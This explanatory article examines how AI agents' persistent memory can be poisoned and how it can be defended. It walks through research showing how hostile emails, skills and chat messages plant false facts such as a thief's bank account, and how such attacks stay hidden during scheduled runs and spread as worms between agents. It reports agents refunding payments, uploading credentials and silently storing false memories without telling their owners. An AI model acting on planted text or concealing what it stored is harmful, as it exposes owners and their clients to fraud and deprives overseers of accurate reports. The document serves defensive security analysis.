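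Other products store the same kinds of state in different places. Anthropic reports that a growing share of its agents' context persists across sessions. It warns that a prompt injection anywhere in that persistent context will load again each time the agent starts.

### One fact, from chat to action

On a Monday in December, Ana tells her agent that a client called Moreau now has 45 days to pay instead of 30. In OpenClaw, the fact could travel like this:

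1. **Writing.** The model outputs a tool call that adds a line to that day's note. If it neglects to, there may be another chance. Before OpenClaw summarises a long conversation to free up space, it runs a silent turn that reminds the model to save anything important.
2. **Ending.** The session closes and the conversation leaves the model's context. The line stays on disk.
3. **Loading.** On Tuesday, Ana starts a new session. OpenClaw puts her profile, the long-term memory and the last two days' notes into the context before she types anything. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an academic group's guide, explains that the agent doesn't choose to read its identity file, because the text is already there when the model starts.
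4. **Searching.** By Friday, Monday's note no longer loads automatically. The model can still find it with a search tool that matches meaning as well as exact words.
5. **Promotion.** A scheduled background process, which OpenClaw calls dreaming, scores the notes, partly by how often searches have found them and how varied those searches were. It adds the ones that qualify to `MEMORY.md`.
6. **Acting.** In January, Ana asks for reminders to everyone who is late. Moreau's invoice is 35 days old, but the prompt now contains the longer payment terms, so the model leaves Moreau out.

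By January, the line may be as short as "Moreau: 45-day terms". Ana did say this, but the line doesn't show that she did, and an identical one could have come from an email. For the user profile, OpenClaw recommends writing preferences as current commands, without dates or status. That saves space and avoids contradictions, but removes details that would help someone judge where a preference came from.

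### Why loaded instructions carry more authority

Text in a file that always loads is present whether or not anyone looks for it, which gives it an advantage over text in a searchable store. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built this advantage into their attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They trained a model to write hostile emails and rewarded it five times as much for getting a false memory into an always-loaded file as for getting the same memory into a searchable store. They chose the factor of five rather than measuring it.

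Where text appears in the context also affects how the model treats it. OpenClaw loads its workspace files into the *system prompt*, which normally holds standing instructions. An email arrives as a tool result, which developers train models to treat as information. If the agent copies a sentence from an email into `AGENTS.md`, OpenClaw loads that sentence into the system prompt in the next session, alongside the owner's rules.

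In live tests, Wang and colleagues put a false fact directly into `MEMORY.md`, and Claude Opus 4.6 took the harmful action in 80% of runs. When they only mentioned the fact earlier in the same conversation, the model did so in 40%. The rates for GPT-5.4 were 85% and 83%, so the extra influence of a memory file depends a good deal on the model.

How the software presents a memory also seems to matter. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) compared five memory systems. Agents using ExpeL, which presents memories as examples of earlier attempts at a task, were the least likely to act on a false memory. The paper attributes this to the model treating its memories as examples rather than established facts.

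However, Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found that models obeyed hostile text more often in the user's part of the context, where some agents load scheduled-task files, than in the system prompt. They attribute this to models treating the system prompt as background and the user's turn as the job to do now. Text near the end of the context may also have more influence. They publish only the labels "high" and "lower" for the two positions, so the size of the gap is unknown.

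Moving memories into a searchable database doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues switched off OpenClaw's always-loaded memory files and replaced them with Mem0, which retrieves memories by similarity of meaning. The attack still succeeded in 85.7% of background runs. The model evidently treated memories from the agent's own store as reliable even when it had to search for them.

### The poisoning sequence

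Now a thief posing as Ana's bank emails her a new account number for incoming payments.

| Stage | What happens | What a check could find at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent goes through the inbox and reads the email | A plausible business email with no command to the agent |
| Store | The agent saves the new account number | A routine write to the agent's own notes |
| End | The session closes and the email leaves the context | Nothing |
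| Return | Weeks later, a new session loads the note without the email | A line in Ana's own records |
| Act | The agent puts the thief's account number in a payment reminder | An email that Ana asked for, addressed to a real client |

The hostile email arrives in one session and the harmful action happens in a later one, so a defence that judges each session separately is unlikely to flag either. Meta's Rule of Two has the same gap.

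An ordinary injection has to reach the agent when the data or tool the attacker wants is available, whereas a poisoned memory can be stored earlier and take effect later. Even if Ana deletes the thief's email, the note remains and can affect every reminder until someone corrects it. The agent may also copy it into other files when it summarises its notes. OpenClaw can import memory files from Claude Code, Codex and Hermes Agent, so an owner who switches to OpenClaw could bring a false memory along.

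Detectors that examine the email or the run do poorly in the published tests. Zhang and colleagues tried three:

- DataSentinel, which checks incoming text for injections, missed 92% of their emails.
- Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still stored the false memory 49% of the time.
- AgentDoG, which compares everything the agent did with the user's request, missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on an agent built with Claude Code's developer kit.

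Detection depends heavily on how an attack is worded. Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two styles, one that gave commands and one that politely stated false facts or made requests. A ChatGPT model prompted to look for injections detected 85% of the commanding messages but only 6% of the polite ones. These detectors are research tools, and the classifiers in Muse or Claude may do better.

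### How the four studies differ

NebuSec altered Muse's memories by running code in the agent's container. The attacks in these studies needed only text, except for some that used skills containing scripts.

| Study | How the hostile content arrives | Agents | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One email from a stranger who gets no feedback | OpenClaw, NanoClaw, Hermes Agent and an agent built with Claude Code's developer kit | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek v4 Flash |
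| Torres and colleagues | An email or calendar invitation | A simulated office assistant with five different memory systems | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Wang and colleagues | Messages in the owner's Telegram chat, or a skill that the owner installs | One live OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |
| Zha and Wang | A message in a channel that several agents read | Three unnamed open-source agents | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

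All of these models are older than today's leading models, and several were small or cheap even when the researchers tested them. Newer models resist ordinary injections much better, so current success rates may be lower, but none of the four studies measures that. OpenClaw has also changed. Its *memory architecture* describes labels that record whether each memory came from the owner, the agent or an untrusted source, but OpenClaw doesn't claim that its checks stop every poisoning attack.

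### Getting a false memory stored

The office assistant stored false memories about 98% of the time. Torres and colleagues used each memory system's default configuration, and such systems tend to keep nearly everything, as full text, a summary or extracted facts. The 98% therefore reflects those defaults more than the models' judgement. The exceptions were Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite incoming text before saving it and sometimes lost the hostile part.

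Wang and colleagues also found that agents rarely refuse a new memory. The four models accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the attempts to plant false knowledge, and between 65% and 96% of the changes to identity files. But the requests arrived through the owner's chat, where an agent ought to accept most changes. The rates therefore measure how little the agents question an instruction that seems to come from the owner, not how often a stranger could deliver such an instruction.

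Poisoning memory through a stranger's email is much harder, because the agent has to decide by itself that the content is worth saving. Zhang and colleagues first tried five kinds of handwritten attack, and none of them got GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 to store anything. They then trained a small model, with about four billion parameters, to write the emails. They trained it against a simulated agent, using a second model to score whether the false memory was stored and whether the reply revealed it. With these emails, GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in 96% of background runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 73%.

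An agent that ignores every crude attempt may still be vulnerable to a well-prepared one. Attackers do all the preparation on their own computers, so the agent's vendor doesn't receive a stream of failed attempts that might alert it.

### Writes the owner doesn't notice

If an agent announces that it has saved a new account number, Ana can tell it to delete the entry. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply, and acted on it in a later session. They tested 56 cases that they had not used in training. In half the runs, the owner asked for an inbox summary, and in the rest the agent checked the inbox on a schedule while the owner was away.

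| Model | Complete success, scheduled run | Complete success, owner asks for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Scheduled runs were more dangerous whichever model the agent used. OpenClaw's default prompt for these runs instructed the agent to reply with a short all-clear code if nothing needed the owner's attention, and the software discarded that reply. An agent that judged the thief's email to be routine could save the account number and reply with the all-clear code.

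In July, OpenClaw delivered messages from scheduled runs only if the owner chose a destination. The newer default sends them to the owner's direct messages. The change probably wouldn't have affected the results much, because the researchers judged all the text the agent produced, including text that OpenClaw would have suppressed. Even when an all-clear message is delivered, the owner learns nothing from it.

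When the owner was present, MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98% of runs. It still did relatively well, but only because it usually revealed what it had done by including its reasoning in the reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that works quietly and answers briefly therefore makes an attack easier to hide. When the owner's request also asked the agent to list its actions, the rate of complete attack success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 dropped from 75% to 1.8%.

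The choice of cases probably raised these rates. The researchers planted 200 false memories directly in OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that led to the intended behaviour. The results therefore cover only memories known to work once stored, at least with that model. An attacker could screen memories the same way, but one who didn't would succeed less often. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't measure how many attacks a spam filter would have stopped. They left out Claude Opus because it cost too much to test.

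### From a stored memory to a harmful action

A stored memory has no effect until the agent loads it and acts on it. In the office assistant, agents acted on the false memory about 60% of the time, but the rate varied widely between systems and was lowest, at 28%, for ExpeL with Llama 3.1 8B. With the GPT and DeepSeek models, the memory systems retrieved the false memory in about 94% of tests.

The content used in an attack can be ordinary. In one of the attacks, a message falsely reports that a colleague has a new email address. Days later, the user asks the assistant to email that colleague something confidential, and the message goes to the attacker.

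Torres and colleagues also tried a standard prompt injection from an existing benchmark. The memory systems stored it about as often, but the agents later acted on it in at most 17% of tests. The injection wasn't written to match a future request, so searches seldom found it. A plausible false fact about a common task worked much better than an open command.

Their assistant had only five simulated days of mail and meetings in memory. After a year of real use, memory would hold thousands of true notes, and a search might not rank a false one highly enough to retrieve it. But Ana's agent has few notes about where clients should send money, so there would be few true notes to outrank a false one on that subject.

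The tests on the live OpenClaw used a real Gmail account, real files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios, including emailing a passport scan to a stranger, refunding customers and deleting the agent's own workspace. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the action without asking for confirmation. The percentages are averages over five runs.

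| What the researchers poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

The first row is a baseline that shows how often the agents acted recklessly without any poisoning. Gemini's baseline rate was high, but it still more than doubled when its knowledge was false. However, half of the knowledge cases planted the text only in the current conversation, so they didn't test persistent memory.

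In one case, the researchers planted a record of a refund routine that had never existed. The agent would normally have asked before refunding a batch of payments, but with the false record in memory, it treated the request as the usual procedure and went ahead. In another, they added an attacker's web address to the owner's profile as a backup location. The agent still recognised that credentials were sensitive, but it uploaded them there because it treated the destination as approved.

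Results for skills varied the most, depending on where the attack was placed. Opus 4.6 followed hostile instructions in a skill's description in only 3.3% of runs, but attacks using harmful code in the skill's script succeeded every time because the model ran the script without reading it. A better model may be more sceptical of text, but that doesn't help with code it never examines.

In all three studies, the researchers also wrote the later request that would make the agent use the false memory. A real attacker has to guess what the owner will ask for. That is difficult for an unusual task such as a batch refund, but easy for payment reminders, which Ana sends every month.

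### Spread from one agent to another

A poisoned agent can poison other agents that read what it writes. Zha and Wang describe the pattern as a write, in which the agent puts hostile text into a file; a re-entry, in which a later run loads the file; and an action, in which the agent does something harmful. In a *worm*, the harmful action includes sending the text to another agent, where the sequence starts again.

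Their tests began with a single message from an account without special privileges, in a channel that several agents could read. The first agent saved the content in its scheduled-task file. At the next scheduled run, the software loaded the file, and the agent posted a message to the channel. Another agent read the message and saved its own version. The chain reached three agents with no human involvement after the first message, both when the agents were of the same type and when they were of different types.

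Agents usually summarise or rephrase what they pass on, so the researchers optimised the attack text to keep its meaning when reworded. They also got a poisoned agent with few permissions to influence one that could run shell commands. The second agent trusted the message because it came from a peer.

The speed depends largely on the interval between scheduled runs. At OpenClaw's usual default in July of one run every 30 minutes, a chain of three agents would take about an hour at most, if each agent read new messages promptly.

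This is the weakest of the four studies for judging how likely an attack is. Zha and Wang report 100% success with both models, one of which, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, but don't give the number of attempts. They also withhold the agents' names and the details of the attack while the developers work on fixes, so others can't easily check the results. The tests show that a chain of three is possible, but not that a worm would keep spreading through hundreds of differently configured agents.

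Ana's agent works alone, so it has no shared channel of this kind. It does email her clients, some of whom may have agents that read their mail, but the study tested chat channels, not email. An agent's permissions also make a difference. Disabling messaging on one type of agent stopped the hostile text from spreading, and disabling file writing stopped it from persisting, but neither restriction alone did both.

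## Protecting and limiting memory

If Ana's agent couldn't write to its memory, it could never save a thief's account number, but Ana would have to tell it every month that Moreau has 45 days to pay. Most defences try to keep the useful notes and stop the harmful ones at some point between the agent reading an email and acting on what it saved. The table lists these defences in order of the stages of poisoning described earlier: read, store, end, return and act.

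| Defence | Stage it interrupts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to store | Store | Some useful notes are lost |
| Recording the source | None alone, but later checks depend on it | Warning labels spread to most notes |
| Separating facts from instructions | Store and return | The agent can't pick up new habits by itself |
| Choosing what to retrieve | Return | A search may leave out a note that matters |
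| Scanning at startup | Return | The owner has to review changed files |
| Expiry and deletion | Return, if the note expires in time | The agent also forgets true things |

### Deciding what to store

One safeguard is to instruct the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. Wang and colleagues tested this against their poisoning attacks on a live OpenClaw agent. Across four models, the share of attacks that changed a file fell from 87% to 5%, but the success rate for legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy, also fell, from 100% to about 6%.

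Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly able to distinguish legitimate updates from attacks, accepting 10% of the former and 3% of the latter. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 13% of legitimate updates and 17% of attacks, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. The researchers checked whether the file had changed after the request, so some blocked updates would presumably have gone through once the owner approved them. In practice, Ana would get a prompt for every new fact and would soon stop reading the prompts.

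Software can make the decision instead. Torres and colleagues built a filter called AM-Sentry with three levels of strictness. The loosest asks a model only whether a memory will be useful, and with GPT-5.4-mini it let in about 97% of the poisoned memories. At the middle level, a model gives each memory four scores from 0 to 1: its usefulness (*u*), its reliability (*r*), how well its origin is known (*o*) and how much it resembles an instruction (*t*). Ordinary code then calculates:

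value = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability = *t* × (1 − *o*)

The filter stores a memory if its value is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has *t* = 1 and *o* = 0.2, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and the filter rejects it. A new bank account number in the same email would probably count as contact information, with *t* = 0.1 and a vulnerability of only 0.08. Even if the model rates the number as completely unreliable (*r* = 0), a usefulness of 1 gives it a value of 0.6, and the filter stores it. The formula is good at stopping commands but poor at stopping false facts, which may be why this level still admitted at least 70% of the poisoned memories with the GPT and Gemini models.

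At the strictest level, a model scores each memory on a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour, override sensitive data or contradict other memories. A second model then checks the scores and the source for signs that the memory manipulated the first model. This level admitted about 15% of poisoned memories with three of the four models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the format.

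In these tests, the filter had little effect on the agent's accuracy. A score from 0 to 1 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones fell by at most 0.04. But the test used the same five simulated days of mail and meetings, and the attackers didn't know about the filter. Someone who trained a model to write emails that pass the checklist would probably succeed more often.

A much simpler measure is to have the agent report what it saves. When the owner also asked for a list of actions, few attacks on OpenClaw stayed hidden, but Zhang and colleagues found that the agent still stored the false memory in 68% of runs. Ana would have to read the list and delete the entry. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 20% of attacks still succeeded without the agent revealing them. Since each write is a tool call, the agent loop could produce the list itself, which would be more reliable than asking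 the model.

### Recording the source

A line such as "Moreau: 45-day terms" is hard to check because nothing shows where it came from. Liu and colleagues argue that every line should carry its date, the model that wrote it and how confident that model was. Otherwise, a stronger model will treat a small model's guess from the week before as fact. Their own agent, nanoMuse, doesn't do this yet, but it records when a line changed and lets the owner undo the change. The copy of Muse's prompt that they read describes a tool that shows, on request, where a memory came from and what it replaced.

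Software outside the model has to write these labels, because a hostile email could otherwise cause the model to record "confirmed by Ana". Zha and Wang propose that once a model has read untrusted content, the software should mark everything the model then writes as untrusted, even if it has reworded the content. The model can't remove the mark. They accept that this marks too much, because no program can determine whether a particular email influenced a particular sentence. As with taint tracking of private data, a mark this broad would soon cover nearly everything the agent writes and be of little use to Ana.

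A label can accurately record the address shown on an email and still mislead about who sent it. Zhang and colleagues point out that email connectors typically give the agent the sender's address as it appears in the message, without the technical data that helps detect forgery. Even a message that passes every forgery check may come from a hijacked account. A careful label would therefore record that an email showed a supplier's address, not that the supplier sent it.

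### A supplier's bank details, stored and challenged

Suppose Ana has her posters printed by a company called Lind. In March she gives the agent Lind's account number from a paper contract. In September an email with Lind's address announces that the company has changed banks. A memory system with source records could hold both:

| | March entry | September entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Lind's account ends in 4417 | Lind's account ends in 9082 |
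| Source | Ana, from the contract | An email showing Lind's address |
| Written by | Ana | The agent, after reading the email |
| Status | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Use in payments | Allowed | Blocked |

1. The software saves the new number as a separate, unconfirmed entry, so it can't overwrite the old one.
2. It finds that the two entries conflict. Liu and colleagues propose that a line the owner wrote should outrank any line a model wrote, so the March entry stands for now.
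3. When Ana asks the agent to prepare Lind's next payment, the software holds it and shows her both numbers with their sources and dates.
4. Ana calls Lind on the phone number in the contract. The email may contain a phone number too, but a thief could have supplied it.
5. If Lind knows nothing about a new bank, Ana rejects the entry, and the software deletes it along with any other notes based on that email. If the change is genuine, she confirms it, and the September entry becomes the current one with Ana as its source.

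The strictest AM-Sentry level would probably have rejected the September entry because it comes from outside and overrides sensitive data. That would stop a thief, but it would also discard a genuine change of bank, and Ana might send money to a closed account. Holding the entry as unconfirmed means she only has to make one phone call.

### Keeping facts apart from instructions

Zha and Wang's defence against agent worms stores candidate memories separately from trusted ones. Automatic summaries, tool results and anything from outside can go only into the candidate store, which never loads automatically. To enter trusted memory, a candidate must fit a fixed format, come from a permitted source, and stay within limits on its scope, authority and lifetime. The model can propose a candidate, but only the surrounding software can move it into trusted memory. When trusted memory loads, the model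 receives only the approved fields, not the original wording.

The software rejects commands, tool permissions and rules about contacting people because they don't fit the format. The agent can't change the files that define its identity and policies at all while it runs, and updates to them arrive through a separate, signed channel.

This design limits what the agent can learn. If Ana mentions that her accountant should get a copy of every large invoice, the agent can't save this as a memory, because it is a rule about contacting someone. She would have to add it to the protected settings herself. Zha and Wang acknowledge that their trusted memory is less expressive than free-form notes.

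The separation also does little to stop a false fact. The thief's account number fits a field for account numbers, so the source requirement has to block it.

### Choosing what to retrieve

Many memory systems select notes by their similarity to the request. The software converts each note and each request into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts about related subjects get similar lists. It then passes the closest matches to the model. But a closely matching note can still be inappropriate to use. When Ana asks the agent to write Moreau a payment reminder, the closest matches may include a note about Moreau's stay in hospital.

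Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe a small add-on called MemGate that reorders the matches. It compares the request with each note and produces a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every number in the note's embedding. Here is how that could work with three invented numbers instead of the usual 384:

- The request is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the hospital note is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both lists have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
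- MemGate produces the multipliers (0.1, 1, 1), which turn the note into (0.06, 0.8, 0).
- After adjusting for the new length, the similarity is about 0.06, and other notes now rank higher.

The multipliers affect only the ranking. A note that still ranks high enough reaches the model in full.

The researchers trained MemGate on 1,640 artificial examples of suitable and unsuitable memories, then tested it on several agents. These are the failure rates for OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model:

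| Failure | No memory | Ordinary memory | With MemGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory from one part of life affects an unrelated task | – | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| The agent agrees with the user's stored beliefs when it should be objective | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| A personal trait changes the safety settings of a tool call | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| The agent helps with a harmful request because a planted backstory makes it seem innocent | 2.5% | 16.8% | 4.4% |

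MemGate almost eliminated leaks between unrelated parts of the user's life but barely reduced the agent's tendency to agree with the user. It added about a tenth of a second to a typical search.

Its effect on useful memories was mixed. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the overall score rose from 38.9 to 40.8. In a separate test, the agent failed to use a helpful memory 6.7% of the time, down from 14.3%. But the score on LoCoMo's open-domain questions fell by about a quarter, from 22.8 to 16.9. That score rose slightly with another model, Qwen-3-8B, so the loss may not be typical.

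The attacker in these tests was the agent's user, who planted the backstory in ordinary conversation, and no test involved a stranger's email. MemGate would probably not protect Ana from a false account number, because the agent needs an account number to handle a payment request.

AM-Sentry has a retrieval check that is better suited to this case. A model reviews each retrieved memory and discards unverifiable claims from untrusted sources and anything that contradicts trusted information. Combined with the strictest storage filter, it reduced complete attacks to below 12% on average with three models and to 20% with Llama. Unlike MemGate, it needs an extra call to a language model whenever the agent retrieves memories.

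### Scanning at startup

A scan of OpenClaw's always-loaded files has to finish before the model receives them. The software could keep a hash of the last version of each file that Ana approved, check the current files against those hashes at startup and withhold any file that has changed.

An ordinary program should do this comparison, because hostile text in the file might influence the result if a model scanned it. Zha and Wang distinguish between reads that pass a file's text to a model and reads by a local program that returns only a short result, such as "valid" or "changed".

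At startup, the software refuses to load a file marked untrusted while the agent can do anything risky, such as send messages or run commands. If this rule applied to every note, the agent would have almost no usable memory, because notes are written to be loaded later. The promotion process for trusted memory exists so that useful notes can still be loaded.

The agent can't avoid reading emails and web pages. After it reads one, it can still summarise and analyse, but the software blocks risky actions or requires approval for them. Zha and Wang found that these measures together stopped all the worm attacks they had demonstrated. They tested the measures on one agent framework and report that normal work continued, but give no figures for delays or lost usefulness.

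They also prove that no worm can keep spreading under this design. The proof assumes that the software checks every load and every risky action, that marks survive between sessions, that the original files are clean, and that only something outside the model can remove a mark. It also assumes that the software always blocks risky actions after the agent has read untrusted content. Ana's agent must read clients' emails and then send reminders, so she would have to approve the reminders herself, and the protection would depend on her noticing a problem.

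Digests don't help with a skill that was malicious when Ana installed it, because the file hasn't changed since. Wang and colleagues tested GuardianClaw, a security skill with a checklist the agent goes through before it acts. With Sonnet 4.5, it cut the success rate of attacks through false knowledge from 89% to 18%, and of attacks through identity files from 85% to 9%. Attacks through other skills still succeeded 64% of the time, because their scripts bypass the checklist. When GuardianClaw was installed but its checklist wasn't loaded at the start of each session, the agent rarely consulted it, and it made little difference.

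### Expiry and deletion

Every entry in Zha and Wang's trusted memory has a maximum lifetime. Notes for a single task get a *lease*, which lets the agent write to them for a fixed period and then ends automatically.

Expiry prevents harm only if a false memory expires before the agent uses it. Ana sends reminders every month, so a false account number that lasts 90 days could affect three rounds of them. A lifetime short enough to prevent this would also make the agent forget Moreau's payment terms before it next needed them.

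The date works better as a prompt to check the entry. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that needs an old entry should compare it with current information, then confirm it, update it or treat it as doubtful, and record which it did. The agent could check Moreau's terms against the latest contract and ask Ana about a tone preference once a year.

Deleting a memory is hard because the agent may have copied it into a summary or a client profile. Source records help with this too. If each note links to the email it came from, the software can find every note based on that email. Without those links, Ana would have to search for every rewording of the false claim.

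### Harm without an attacker

Most mistakes in Ana's memory files will probably have innocent causes. Moreau's terms might return to 30 days while the old note remains, so the agent never sends a reminder. The agent might also misread a joke as a preference, or save a guess that later sessions treat as fact.

A true memory can do harm in the wrong setting. If an agent remembers that Moreau's hospital stay explained one late payment, it might mention the stay in a later reminder to a colleague in Moreau's accounts department. The tests in *Beyond Similarity* suggest that models differ greatly in how well they avoid this. With OpenClaw's memory, an unrelated memory affected the answer in 2% of cases with GPT-5.1, 25% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35.5% with Gemini 3 Pro. The cases were chosen to provoke the failure, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use.

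An agent that remembers that a user is impatient or likes minimal effort may apply that trait to a tool call and skip an approval step, a log or a way to undo the action. For example, after a user says "I hate long forms", it might skip the backup before reorganising a folder, which the user probably didn't intend. Sonnet 4.6 made such changes in 23% of tests without memory and 77% with OpenClaw's memory. With MemGate, the rate fell to between 26% and 29% across the agents tested.

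Much of what an agent stores is about people who never agreed to be recorded. Muse keeps a file on each person or group important to its owner, and background jobs update these files. Moreau can't see or correct what Ana's agent has recorded about the hospital stay, and may not know that Ana uses an agent. Ana can at least tell the agent to save only what it needs for the invoice, such as "payment expected in May", and leave out the reason.

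### What owners can see, change and delete

According to Liu and colleagues, Muse's owners can open and edit its memory files. The runtime also keeps a separate bank of memories, so correcting a file may not correct every copy.

Owners of dots have less control. Disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already retained, according to OpenAI privacy documentation cited in Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. Owners also can't delete individual memories. If Ana's dot had saved a thief's account number from her mailbox, she couldn't remove it by disconnecting the mailbox or deleting that one entry. Until OpenAI offers individual deletion, she would be wise to decide what a dot may read before connecting an account.

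Claude Cowork's memory is stored in several places. Ana can open, edit, copy or delete the instruction files and notes in a connected folder as she would any other document. Anthropic lists Claude's product memory and the saved state of scheduled tasks separately, so clearing the folder doesn't clear them.

Vendors may also use this material for training. Liu and colleagues describe the usual practice in 2026 as training on chats unless the user opts out. Their own project, nanoMuse, has a similar default. New accounts on its community server share chat text with the project's own models until the owner turns this off, though the developers say they are unsure about this choice. Opting out of training doesn't delete anything from an agent's memory, and deleting a memory doesn't necessarily delete the chat it came from, so Ana has to manage her training setting, memories and chats separately.

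### Readable files or a managed memory bank

Readable memory files let an owner find and correct a false line without special tools, and move the notes to another agent. They offer little protection if nobody reads them. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of hostile emails, assume that owners don't routinely inspect memory, because owners use the agent through a chat window and the notes pile up over weeks. Any program that can write to the folder can also change the files.

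A managed bank can require every write to pass through one piece of software, which makes it easier to enforce source labels, fixed formats and expiry dates. These protections aren't automatic, and the hostile emails worked about as well against Mem0, a managed bank, as against OpenClaw's files. Ana would be best served by a bank that enforces the rules and shows her its contents as readable text. It would list recent changes first, because she might well check five new lines a week but is unlikely to reread three hundred old ones.

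### Remembering or starting fresh

An agent that starts every session with no memory can't carry a poisoned note forward, and what it read in March about Moreau's hospital stay won't come up in May. The agent also can't learn over time. Ana loses nothing by starting fresh for a one-off task, such as summarising a document from a stranger. That session shouldn't be able to write to long-term memory either.

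For recurring work, developers can keep a separate memory for each purpose. The invoice task could load clients' payment terms and preferred tone but nothing from Ana's personal correspondence. This would prevent many of the leaks that MemGate is designed to filter out, although the agent would occasionally miss a useful connection, such as a holiday that clashes with a deadline.

The agent also doesn't need to remember everything it uses. When it needs an account number, it should look it up each time in the contract or accounting records where Ana already has the right one, instead of storing it, because a wrong number can cost thousands of euros. It can reasonably keep notes about tone in memory, since a mistake there leads only to an awkward email.

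## Remote commands and unattended work

Ana can still ask her agent to send this month's reminders when she is on a train. Her command passes through several systems before it reaches her computer, and the software has to verify that she sent it. She also can't watch the agent work, and if she scheduled the task weeks ago, she may not know it is running.

### From phone to desktop with Dispatch

In March 2026 Anthropic released Dispatch, a Cowork feature for sending commands from a phone. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* describes it as a single conversation that the user can continue on the phone or the computer. Ordinary new Cowork tasks on individual plans now run in the cloud, but Dispatch works on the user's computer, which must be awake with the desktop app open.

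Pluto Security traced the route of a message through the software's logs. Ana's request would travel like this:

1. She types it in the Claude app on her phone. The app is signed in to her Claude account, so Anthropic's servers accept the message as hers.
2. The servers pass it to the desktop app, which keeps a connection open to receive messages. Her computer has registered as a Dispatch host.
3. The desktop app gives the message to a long-running parent agent, which starts a child session for the task.
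4. The child session uses the folders, connectors and apps that Ana has already set up, and the result returns to her phone by the same route.

Authentication relies mostly on the Claude account. Artificial Corner's *How to Run Claude Cowork Tasks From Your Phone*, a newsletter guide, describes pairing the phone with the desktop and then confirming on the computer that the user is signed in on the phone. Pluto Security found nothing in the logs to show whether a command sent after pairing came from the phone or the keyboard.

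Someone who takes over Ana's account, or picks up her unlocked phone, can therefore give commands as Ana. Approval prompts are little help, because Dispatch forwards them to the phone, where the thief can approve them. A prompt would add a second check only if it went to a different device or required a fingerprint.

The phone also shows Ana less than her desktop would. Claude reports the outcome rather than every step. Pluto Security saw an agent request folder access five times in one session, each time showing the user little more than a folder name. In several tests, the phone view seemed stuck while the agent was still working on the desktop.

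The Dispatch conversation never resets, and users can't start a second one. Separate child sessions limit what any one task can see, but their results go back to the same parent conversation. A misleading summary from one task could therefore still be in the parent's context when Ana requests the next.

### A cloud session that reaches back to the computer

Ana can also start a cloud session from her phone or browser, which only needs to sign in to Anthropic's servers. The session gets files from her connected folders by making local tool calls through the desktop app, and Anthropic checks each call against her permissions before it runs. When the desktop app is offline, the session can't reach her computer.

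An intruder in Ana's account could use this route to reach her connected folders while the app is online. The intruder could get into her inbox at any time, because the servers hold the email token and can use it without her laptop. Closing the laptop protects files the agent hasn't yet copied, but not her email.

Companies can require employees to enrol a trusted device and to have signed in recently before they use cloud sessions, so a stolen password alone would not be enough to get in. Anthropic lists this among its controls for organisations, so Ana apparently can't turn it on for herself, but she can secure the account she signs in with. If a service signs her in through an emailed link, anyone who controls her mailbox can also control the agent.

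### OpenClaw through a chat app

OpenClaw receives remote commands through its *gateway*, a program on the owner's computer or server, rather than through a vendor account. The gateway takes messages from chat apps and passes them to the agent loop. If Ana used Telegram, her message would go from her phone to Telegram's servers and then to the gateway, which would check the sender's Telegram identity.

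According to OpenClaw's documentation, an unknown sender gets a short pairing code, and the gateway ignores their messages until the owner approves it. Pairing keeps out people who only have the agent's address, but it can't detect someone else using Ana's Telegram account. That account now also controls access to her files and possibly a shell, but she opened it to talk to friends and may not have secured it with that in mind.

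| What the attacker takes over | Dispatch | Cloud session | OpenClaw through Telegram |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account that sends commands | The files, connectors and apps Ana has set up on her desktop | Her connectors at any time, and connected folders while the desktop app is online | Whatever OpenClaw can reach |
| Ana's unlocked phone | The same, and the attacker can answer prompts | The same, and the attacker can answer prompts | The same, and any confirmation sent to the chat |
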